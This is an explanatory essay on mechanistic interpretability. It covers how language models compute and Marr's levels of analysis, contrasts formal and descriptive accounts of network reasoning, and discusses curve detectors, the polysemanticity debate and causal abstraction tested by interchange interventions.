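# Formal and non-formal accounts of a neural network's reasoning

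## What there is to explain when a network reasons

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Large language models, the networks behind chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, can add numbers, write software and prove theorems, but no programmer wrote the rules by which they do it. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight in it, but people can seldom tell from the weights alone why the network gave a particular answer. Some researchers look for the explanation in mathematics, while others think that careful description, philosophical theories of meaning or plain language could supply all or part of it.

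### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and puts out a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or part of a word. It starts by replacing each token of the text with a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. This list is the first state of a running vector, one for each position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors as they stand and adds its result to them:

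new vector = old vector + the layer's result

Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

A typical layer has two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then works on each position separately. The arithmetic is simple. A single unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights stay the same from one text to the next. The numbers a layer computes while processing a particular text are its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, likens them to neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode.

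After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Ordinary software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

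In the first and longest part of training, the procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next in existing text, and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Later stages reward useful answers. The resulting network can be very large. Qwen 3.8 Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.4 trillion weights, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog.

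### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Most current models write out a chain of thought, which is working in ordinary language, before they give an answer. A test that Willison ran on a much smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, shows why this text needs to be distinguished from the reasoning itself. He asked the model to add pairs of numbers up to 13 digits long. It got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right (23.57%) with written reasoning switched off, and 167 of 169 in a smaller run with it switched on. For one of the longer sums, it wrote out the method schoolchildren use, lining up the digits and adding from right to left, carrying a 1 where a column came to more than 9.

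The written working helps the model compute the answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of the text it processes next, so it can split a sum too long to finish in one go into a series of short ones. But the text does not show how the network got 15 after writing "6 + 9 =", because that computation happened in the activations. With reasoning switched off, the model still got all 30 of its sums of two two-digit numbers right, so it must have computed those answers without any written working.

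Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between a model and a system. The model is the network, which produces one set of probabilities for one input. The system is the model plus the software that picks tokens, runs the loop and perhaps calls other tools. A chain of thought belongs to the system. It takes experiments to find out how far it also reveals what happens inside the model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which it proved unreliable.

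### Complete knowledge without understanding

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about, tries to explain networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. Its researchers have more complete access to what they study than other scientists do. They know all the weights and the full architecture. They can compute the output for any input, measure every intermediate value exactly, repeat an experiment with the same result, and change any number to see what follows. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of one of the field's leading teams, opens with this remark about networks: "nobody really knows how they work internally".

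Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability reverses the usual order of science. Physicists observe things and then look for the mathematics that describes them, whereas interpretability researchers start with a mathematical object and have to observe it, as a naturalist would, to find out what it does.

What they call the straightforward explanation of why a network f gives the output y for an input x is a list of every multiplication and addition in between. This trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, and one exists for every network and every input. It is nearly worthless as an explanation because it is far too long to take in and mentions nothing that a person would recognise as a reason. It also covers only one input, so a proof that the network outputs 71 for 34 + 37 does not establish what it will output for 35 + 37. Mathematical rigour therefore does not produce understanding by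 itself. This does not show that understanding is possible without mathematics, since a shorter and better-chosen proof might provide it.

Only people who have the weights face the puzzle in full. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems keep weights and training data private, so outsiders can often study only the systems' behaviour.

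In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra correctly named the game, Breakout, with 99% confidence. According to Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, it correctly identified all four game networks in the experiment and three others that drew shapes. Honnibal objects that readers will think Astra also worked without tools in the larger experiments, where it wrote Python programs to analyse a network of 7.2 million weights and a language model whose mathematics it improved.

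Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, explains why the small cases were tractable. The games used a 10-by-10 grid with labelled inputs for things such as the player and moving objects. Of the weights, 16,000 connected that grid directly to the first layer. Three lines of code turn those weights into a map of the squares that matter for each kind of object, and for Breakout the player's squares form a line along the bottom. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with a far weaker model. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the findings rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems.

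These objections don't overturn the basic result that raw weights can be legible, at least in a network about 140 million times smaller than Qwen 3.8 Max. But naming the game only identifies what the network is for. How it chooses a move is a separate question, and an old distinction from the study of vision helps separate the two.

### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that nobody can understand a complex system by adding up what they know of its smallest parts. Physicists, for example, describe a bottle of gas by its temperature and pressure, not with an equation for each particle. Marr held that fully understanding any device that processes information requires answers at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

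An account at the computational level explains what a device does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for together or in two piles. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer where they started. These conditions rule out multiplication without any mention of how the machine works. Marr says they define addition, which is slightly too strong, because adding hours on a clock face also satisfies them.

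The algorithmic level describes how a device such as a cash register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary, or XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice of notation affects which procedures are practical. Carrying digits from right to left is easy in decimal and binary but does not work in Roman numerals. Most cash registers use decimal digits and carry.

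The implementation level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that played perfect tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to work out the others. Marr thought the computational level was the most important. He compared studying vision through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes no sense without aerodynamics.

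The scheme separates what researchers know about a neural network from what they don't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them at the implementation level, and say that researchers know essentially everything about that level formally. Researchers also know something about the computational level, because people chose the training objective. Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that follows from that objective alone, without looking inside the network. A network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, behaved as predicted. When it had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

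Most of the remaining work is at the middle level. "Predict the next token" describes the whole network's task, but not the procedure the network uses for addition or anything else it has learned. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) judges that methods of explanation still lag far behind the goal of accounting for everything these models do. Researchers also disagree about which level their findings belong to. Ku and colleagues place the study of artificial neurons and circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation) at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the explanations from such study to be algorithmic.

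### Formal accounts, scores and descriptions

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, and someone proposes that its twelfth layer holds the carry. They could state this idea in quite different ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of account | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal account | For every pair of numbers from 10 to 99, a stated function of the layer-12 activations equals 1 if the units digits sum to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. | Prove it, or compute all 8,100 cases |
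| Numerical score | The idea that layer 12 holds the carry correctly predicted the effect of altering that layer in 94% of trials. | Rerun the test |
| Non-formal account | The network adds the units, keeps track of the carry, and then adds the tens. | Understanding, argument and observation |

A formal account is an explanation stated as a defined mathematical relation, so anyone can prove or compute whether it holds. The "stated function" in the example is an alignment map, a rule that matches activations to variables in the explanation. A non-formal account uses words and concepts that have no complete mathematical definition, but it may still be precise enough to be false. For example, the sentence in the last row would be false if the network looked up each sum in something like a memorised table.

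A score measures how well an explanation did on some test. The explanation itself may be a sentence of plain English, though people often take the score for a formal account because it is a number. A researcher who sees a score of 94% still doesn't know whether the explanation holds for sums outside the test, or whether the test was a good one. The distinction between formal and non-formal accounts is not always sharp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to a model to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer "closely match" the model's own. This definition becomes a formula once someone decides how to measure closeness and how close is close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the decision depends on what the explanation is for, since someone who wants guarantees about a dangerous system needs more precision than someone who wants a rough means of steering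 it.

### Four tasks for an explanation

"Must an account of a network's reasoning be mathematical?" sounds like one question, but it covers at least four jobs.

An account of a network's reasoning has to pick out the network's parts, because a network does not come divided into useful pieces. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that the obvious candidates, such as single neurons, often have no recognisable role, and that when researchers use automatic methods to find better parts, the number they find depends on the settings they choose. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct division. If they are right, the best division will depend on whether the aim is to control the network, predict its behaviour or detect when it is deceiving someone.

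The account also has to explain what the parts mean. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state is about. A particular pattern of activations might be the vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge its content. Williams and colleagues complain that the word "feature" is used for both. Using it only for the property that the activations represent is clearer. A measurement can show that a pattern appears whenever a text mentions the bridge. Whether that is enough to make the pattern about the bridge, rather than San Francisco or tourist landmarks, depends on what gives a representation its content.

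Then someone has to show that the account is true of this network. Many procedures give the same sums, so matching the outputs is weak evidence that a network uses a particular one. A faithful account also matches what happens inside the network. Showing that an account is faithful is the job that seems to need mathematics most, though an experiment can support an unproved claim.

Finally, a person has to understand the account, so the audience matters as much as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations compress what they explain, but that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to follow. They also raise the possibility of "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no human could grasp. They conjecture, without offering an argument, that few or none of these exist, and they think the whole field depends on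 this conjecture.

Mathematics may be necessary for some of these tasks but not others. The complete trace of a computation proves what the network did with one input, but it doesn't help the reader understand the computation. A model's own explanation of how it added two numbers can immediately satisfy the reader even if it is false.

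## Explaining a network by observing and describing it

The simplest way to explain part of a neural network is to watch what activates it and describe the pattern in words. Biologists worked this way long before they had equations for most of what they saw, and some interpretability researchers think their own field is at the same stage. These explanations are non-formal, but researchers can still use them to make predictions and can discover that an explanation is wrong.

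### From a neuron to a description

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network from 2014 that learned to classify photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that a family of neurons (the units that make up the network) in one of its early layers detects curves.

The researchers collected the photographs that activated each neuron most strongly. These reliably contained a curve at a particular angle, while photographs that activated the neuron less contained rougher curves or curves at a slightly different angle. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. This also produced curves. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a set of photographs might share some property unrelated to the neuron.

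The name "curve detector" allowed the researchers to predict that artificial curves would activate the neurons on any background, and that straight lines and sharp corners would have little effect. Both predictions held. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron that had responded to it gradually stopped and the neuron for the next angle began responding. The family of neurons covered the full 360 degrees.

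The other tests concerned the neurons' connections. InceptionV1's neurons use the version of the arithmetic that turns negative sums into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + b)

Each *a* is the output of an earlier neuron at some position in the image, each *w* is a weight, and *b* is a constant. Earlier neurons with positive weights excite the later neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it. The full curve detectors get much of their input from simpler ones in earlier layers, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights links each simple detector to each full one. When Olah and colleagues displayed such a grid as a picture, the positive weights formed a curve, surrounded by weights near or below zero. So a full detector responds most when short pieces of curve lie end to end along an arc, each at the right angle. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along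 the same arc.

The researchers then set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for a description in words, but it is incomplete because many smaller weights remained unexplained and some rare kind of image might also activate the neurons.

The curve detectors and their inputs form a circuit. Olah and colleagues traced a longer circuit, across four layers, that detects dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to either. The researchers were surprised that training had produced this procedure, because a much cruder one, such as checking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, could have worked. They also hadn't expected the "high-low frequency detectors", neurons that respond to fine detail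 on one side and smooth texture on the other. These probably help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Such cases are some evidence that the method does more than confirm researchers' expectations.

A harder test of someone's understanding of a circuit is to have them predict what will change when they edit its weights. Later researchers built stricter tests on the same principle, such as interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of a network into another.

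### The argument from the microscope

*Zoom In* also defends this way of working. Olah and colleagues had the impression that people in their field worried their research was too qualitative to be taken seriously. They replied with the history of the microscope, which by their account had little scientific importance for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and scientists counted cells only later.

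Olah and colleagues then made three claims about networks, modelled on the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. They claimed that features are the basic units of networks and correspond either to single neurons or to weighted combinations of neurons, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative, and pointed out that Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong. They also called their evidence for similarity across networks anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in InceptionV1 and in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet.

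Olah and Jermyn go further in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, warning against relying on numbers too early. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same averages, spreads and correlation but look very different when plotted. Researchers in a young field do not know which numbers to trust, so they can measure something carefully and still learn little because the measurement does not track the property that matters. Olah and Jermyn's own team had a new method for extracting features that looked promising in summary statistics, and they discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

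They propose telling real qualitative results from imaginary ones by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise and with no other possible source. They say Hooke's cells and the curve-shaped weights qualify, while some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, do not. These maps can look detailed, but much of the detail comes from the original photograph.

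The history shows that a science can make great discoveries before it has good measurements, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability is doing so, because it is a success chosen in hindsight. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell drew detailed maps of canals on Mars. His maps were also highly structured, but the structure came from the observer, and better observations showed that the canals did not exist.

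### What philosophers ask of an explanation

A description can be true without explaining anything. Philosophers of science have proposed several tests for whether a description explains, and the tests differ in how much mathematics they require.

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the most formal account of explanation. They held that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, at least one of which is a general law. For example, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure can explain why a balloon grew in the sun. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast this law with the statement that all members of a certain school board are bald. That statement may also be true, but only by coincidence, so it can't explain why any member is bald.

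Deducing a fact is not enough to explain it. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the height of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a researcher might be able to work out from a network's output what an early layer must have contained, but this would not explain why the layer contained it.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver based explanation on mechanisms rather than laws. To explain how a nerve cell passes on a signal, biologists describe its parts, what the parts do and how their arrangement leads from the starting conditions to the result. The description of the curve circuit is an explanation of this type. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook applied the idea to AI in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argue that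 much work on explaining AI divides the problem into pieces and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They think researchers should adopt the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how an organism is organised.

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation has to show what would have been different if something else had been different. A barometer falls before a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by moving the needle, so the reading does not explain the weather. Similarly, a neuron could become active whenever a dog appears and yet have no effect on the network's answer. Observation alone would never reveal this, so someone has to switch the neuron off and see whether the answer changes.

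In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists need theories that are intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to a certain arc can guess what it will do if the picture is upside down. The raw weights contain the same information, but hardly anyone could make that guess from them. Intelligibility also depends on the reader's training, so an explanation that is intelligible to an engineer may not be intelligible to a judge.

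Of these accounts, only Hempel and Oppenheim's makes formal deduction part of the definition of an explanation. Woodward's requires variables that someone can change and measure, and an experimenter can often do this without a proof. De Regt's can even count against a formal explanation that is too long for anyone to use.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine several of these ideas in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which covers explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

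A model-level explanation is about the network itself and leaves out the software around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, as opposed to fictions that help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the chain of causes from input to output without gaps. Correlations do not meet this condition, since ice cream sales rise and fall with shark attacks, for instance, but neither explains the other. Statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood, do not meet it either. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

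The definition excludes some good explanations, such as the one that correctly predicted GPT-4's errors in counting letters. That explanation was falsifiable, but it relied on the training objective and described no mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that work outside the definition can be useful. They want to distinguish one kind of explanation from others.

They require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation that only gives the same outputs is behaviourally faithful. For example, two programs can both sort a list correctly, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and the other by repeatedly picking out the smallest item. A description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second but describes the wrong procedure.

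This assumes that there is a right procedure to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that the computations that exploit them already form an implicit explanation of its behaviour. Finding that explanation can be hard. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they mention two teams that studied the same kind of network on the same algorithmic task and produced mechanisms that each looked valid but contradicted each other.

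### Virtues that can be computed and virtues that need judgement

To choose between rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several philosophical traditions and give formulas for most of them. In the table, E is the explanation, B is the background theory, and P is probability. The last column is an assessment of what each formula leaves open.

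| Virtue | Definition | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(observed data given E) | How to turn E into probabilities |
| Precision | The expected value of log P(data given E) over possible data | Which data are possible |
| Prior | P(E given B) | How plausible E was to begin with |
| Co-explanation | log of P(all the data given E) divided by the product of P(each item given E) | What counts as one item of data |
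| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) | Which new data to collect |
| Consistency | E does not imply a contradiction | How to translate E into logic |
| Parsimony | The number of entities in E | What counts as an entity |
| Conciseness | The length of E in bits, given B | Which language to write it in |
| Complexity | The length of the shortest program that generates E | How to estimate it |
| Being hard to vary | E is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) minus complexity | Which changes to E count as small |
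| Falsifiability | E makes clear, testable predictions | What result would count against E |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general laws or universal principles | What counts as a law |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these, so an invented example may help. Suppose two neurons are each active in half of a set of images. An explanation that treats them as unrelated gives a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼ that both are active in a particular image. An explanation on which both respond to the same curve gives ½. Each neuron on its own is equally likely to be active under both explanations, so the improvement of log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit comes entirely from connecting them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a similar quantity, averaged over possible data, unification.

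The condition that an explanation be hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch and is meant to catch explanations that people patch whenever they fail. Suppose a "cat detector" responds to a car. Renaming it a "cat or car detector" makes the explanation more accurate but also more complex, so the score rises only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that the formulas will make comparisons more objective, and they probably will when the explanation is already a mathematical model. But "this neuron detects curves" assigns no probabilities until someone decides how often, and how strongly, a curve detector should respond. After that, calculating accuracy is ordinary arithmetic. Complexity is harder to measure, because mathematicians have proved that no program can compute, in every case, the length of the shortest program that produces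 a given output. Researchers have to estimate it, so the score for being hard to vary also depends on that estimate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call parsimony slippery, because a very complicated object and a very simple one can each count as one entity.

No formula in the table measures whether anyone understands the explanation. The zip file that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention would score well on conciseness and accuracy, although it explains nothing. Whether an explanation will help people understand depends on the reader, so nobody can compute it from the explanation alone. Someone has to give people the explanation and see what they can do with it.

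### How descriptions mislead

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made the best-known case against this style of research in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). They argued that interpretability relied too much on intuition, and that this had already led to false conclusions. A researcher would present a striking image, or name a neuron after whatever seemed to activate it, and people would find the result convincing because it looked familiar. Often the researcher had not said in advance what evidence would count against the claim, so it was not really a hypothesis.

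Neurons that respond to a single category, such as dogs, were one of their main examples. A network may not rely on the neurons that people find easiest to interpret, because how easy a neuron is to interpret depends partly on the observer. It takes an experiment to find out how much a neuron matters to the network. In separate work, the same two researchers penalised networks during training for having such selective neurons, and the networks often classified images about as well as they did without the penalty.

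Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how a careful observer can still misinterpret a neuron. A common way to interpret a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is to run many sentences through the model, read the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several collections of text, the top sentences from one collection would suggest a clear meaning for a neuron, and those from another would suggest a different but equally clear meaning. The same thing happened with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

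Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets. Each dataset contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and BERT represents different datasets in somewhat different regions of its activation space. The sentences at the top of a list can therefore resemble each other because they come from the same dataset. They recommended testing every interpretation on more than one dataset.

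Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the task, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to a growing number of similar results in AI, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives. Comparison with an untrained network is also a useful check on the signal of structure, because training did not create a pattern that appears without it.

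These criticisms apply much more to some descriptions than to others. The case for the curve detectors included artificial images designed to test the hypothesis, the weights that produce the response, and a working replica, so it did not depend on a list of top photographs. A researcher who reads twenty sentences and picks a label has completed only the first step of such an investigation.

### The cat and car neuron, reread

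*Zoom In* also described a kind of neuron that seemed to limit the whole approach. One neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and insisted that it was detecting those things and "not some subtle shared feature". Such neurons make circuits hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

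Researchers found a neuron that responded cleanly to cars, but in the next layer the information about cars appeared to be spread across neurons that mainly detected dogs. They attributed this to what they called superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones, as long as the features seldom appear together. If that is right, studying single neurons is the wrong approach. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method is not theory-free, because it assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they combine by addition.

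Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew its conclusion in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread both examples. The Chinese article *Overturning Everything* (Gao, 2026) describes the new reading, in which the cat and car neuron responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat. Rounded things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. The supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether they are dogs or cars.

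Gao also explains how the tools could have misled people. A program that optimises an image for the highest possible activation will add anything that raises it. With a network trained on so many photographs of cats and dogs, that can include a lot of whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the program to stay close to how real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at what suppressed each neuron, and for the dog neurons they removed parts of the circuit to see what changed.

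Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car.

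For language models his figures are lower and more tentative. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", since the two can mean different things. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that still look mixed began with one meaning that then expanded. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

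All these figures depend on judgements about what counts as a single job, such as how weak an activation can be before it stops mattering, and whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Cammarata discusses both problems and says he included a percentage because early readers felt lost without one. The judging tools can also be wrong. One used only earlier words, so it assigned several unrelated jobs to a Titanic neuron that was often active because "boat" was about to come next. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but it used a different model and a different test, so the difference between that figure and 90% does not measure progress.

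Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. "V shape" is also a broad description, and a sufficiently broad description will fit almost any set of images, a problem Leavitt and Morcos would recognise. It does make new predictions, though. A plain drawing of a V, with no cat or car, should activate the neuron, and a circle should suppress it. The description also has to account for the cat legs.

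Other researchers have tested single neurons in language models more systematically. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Another model, given only a description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easier comparison than passages on a closely related subject would be. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. This result is more convincing because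 it shows that the description captures something the network uses. The researchers still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, respond to the BERT problem by studying a neuron's effect rather than what activates it. What activates a neuron can seem different from one dataset to the next. But an active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, and that list is the same whatever text is chosen. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A description of what activates it would make it look polysemantic, and an automatically generated one did not mention John at all, but its effect is easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap found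 that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Not all results favour neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. AlexNet is an old image network, so this does not refute findings about modern language models, but it shows that the best unit of description may differ between networks.

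Size is a more general difficulty. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of their model's neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a correct one-line description of every neuron, an account of how the largest model chose a single token would run to about 286,000 lines, and a reader would still need to know how those neurons work together.

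## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

To find out how neurons work together, some researchers write down a whole algorithm that a person could follow, then run experiments to test whether the network follows it too. The most developed form of this approach is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into three steps: propose an algorithm, look for the places in the network that might hold its variables, and test those places by copying activations from one run of the network into another.

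Researchers who use this method treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from the others. To intervene on the model, researchers set one variable to a chosen value and recalculate everything that depends on that variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example from a tiny network that works with true and false values. For one input, a hidden unit had the value -0.34 and the output was -1.2, which counts as false. Setting that unit to 1.34 raised the output to 0.48, which counts as true.

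The aim is to link the network's activations to an algorithm that people can interpret. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls such a link a "gold standard" of interpretability.

### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two and then add the third, so the hypothesis is that the network does the same:

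S = a + b, then output = S + c

To test a proposed algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which matches the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The explanation leaves out activations that aren't matched to any variable. Suppose the map places the variable S at a location L in the middle of the network.

The test is called an interchange intervention. It uses two inputs, a source and a base:

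1. Run the network on the source, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L.
2. Run it on the base, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations at L with the recorded ones.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and read the answer.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, while c is still 3, so the answer should be 12.

Without the swap, the network would answer 6 for the base and 15 for the source. It has probably never had to produce 12 from this mixture of activations, which makes 12 a risky prediction. In symbols, with N for the network and A for the algorithm, the hypothesis requires that

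N(base; L ← source) = A(base; S ← source)

for every choice of base and source. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and therefore a million pairs, which a computer could easily check for a small network.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition. Someone can intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and apply it to the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place:

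τ(N after intervention i) = A after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. If the condition holds for every intervention the map covers, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

### What the answers would show

Other answers to the swap would count against the hypothesis in different ways.

| Network's answer | What the swap seems to have moved |
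|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing that affects the output |
| 9 | One of the three numbers |
| 12 | Two of the numbers, or their sum |
| 15 | All three numbers, or their total |
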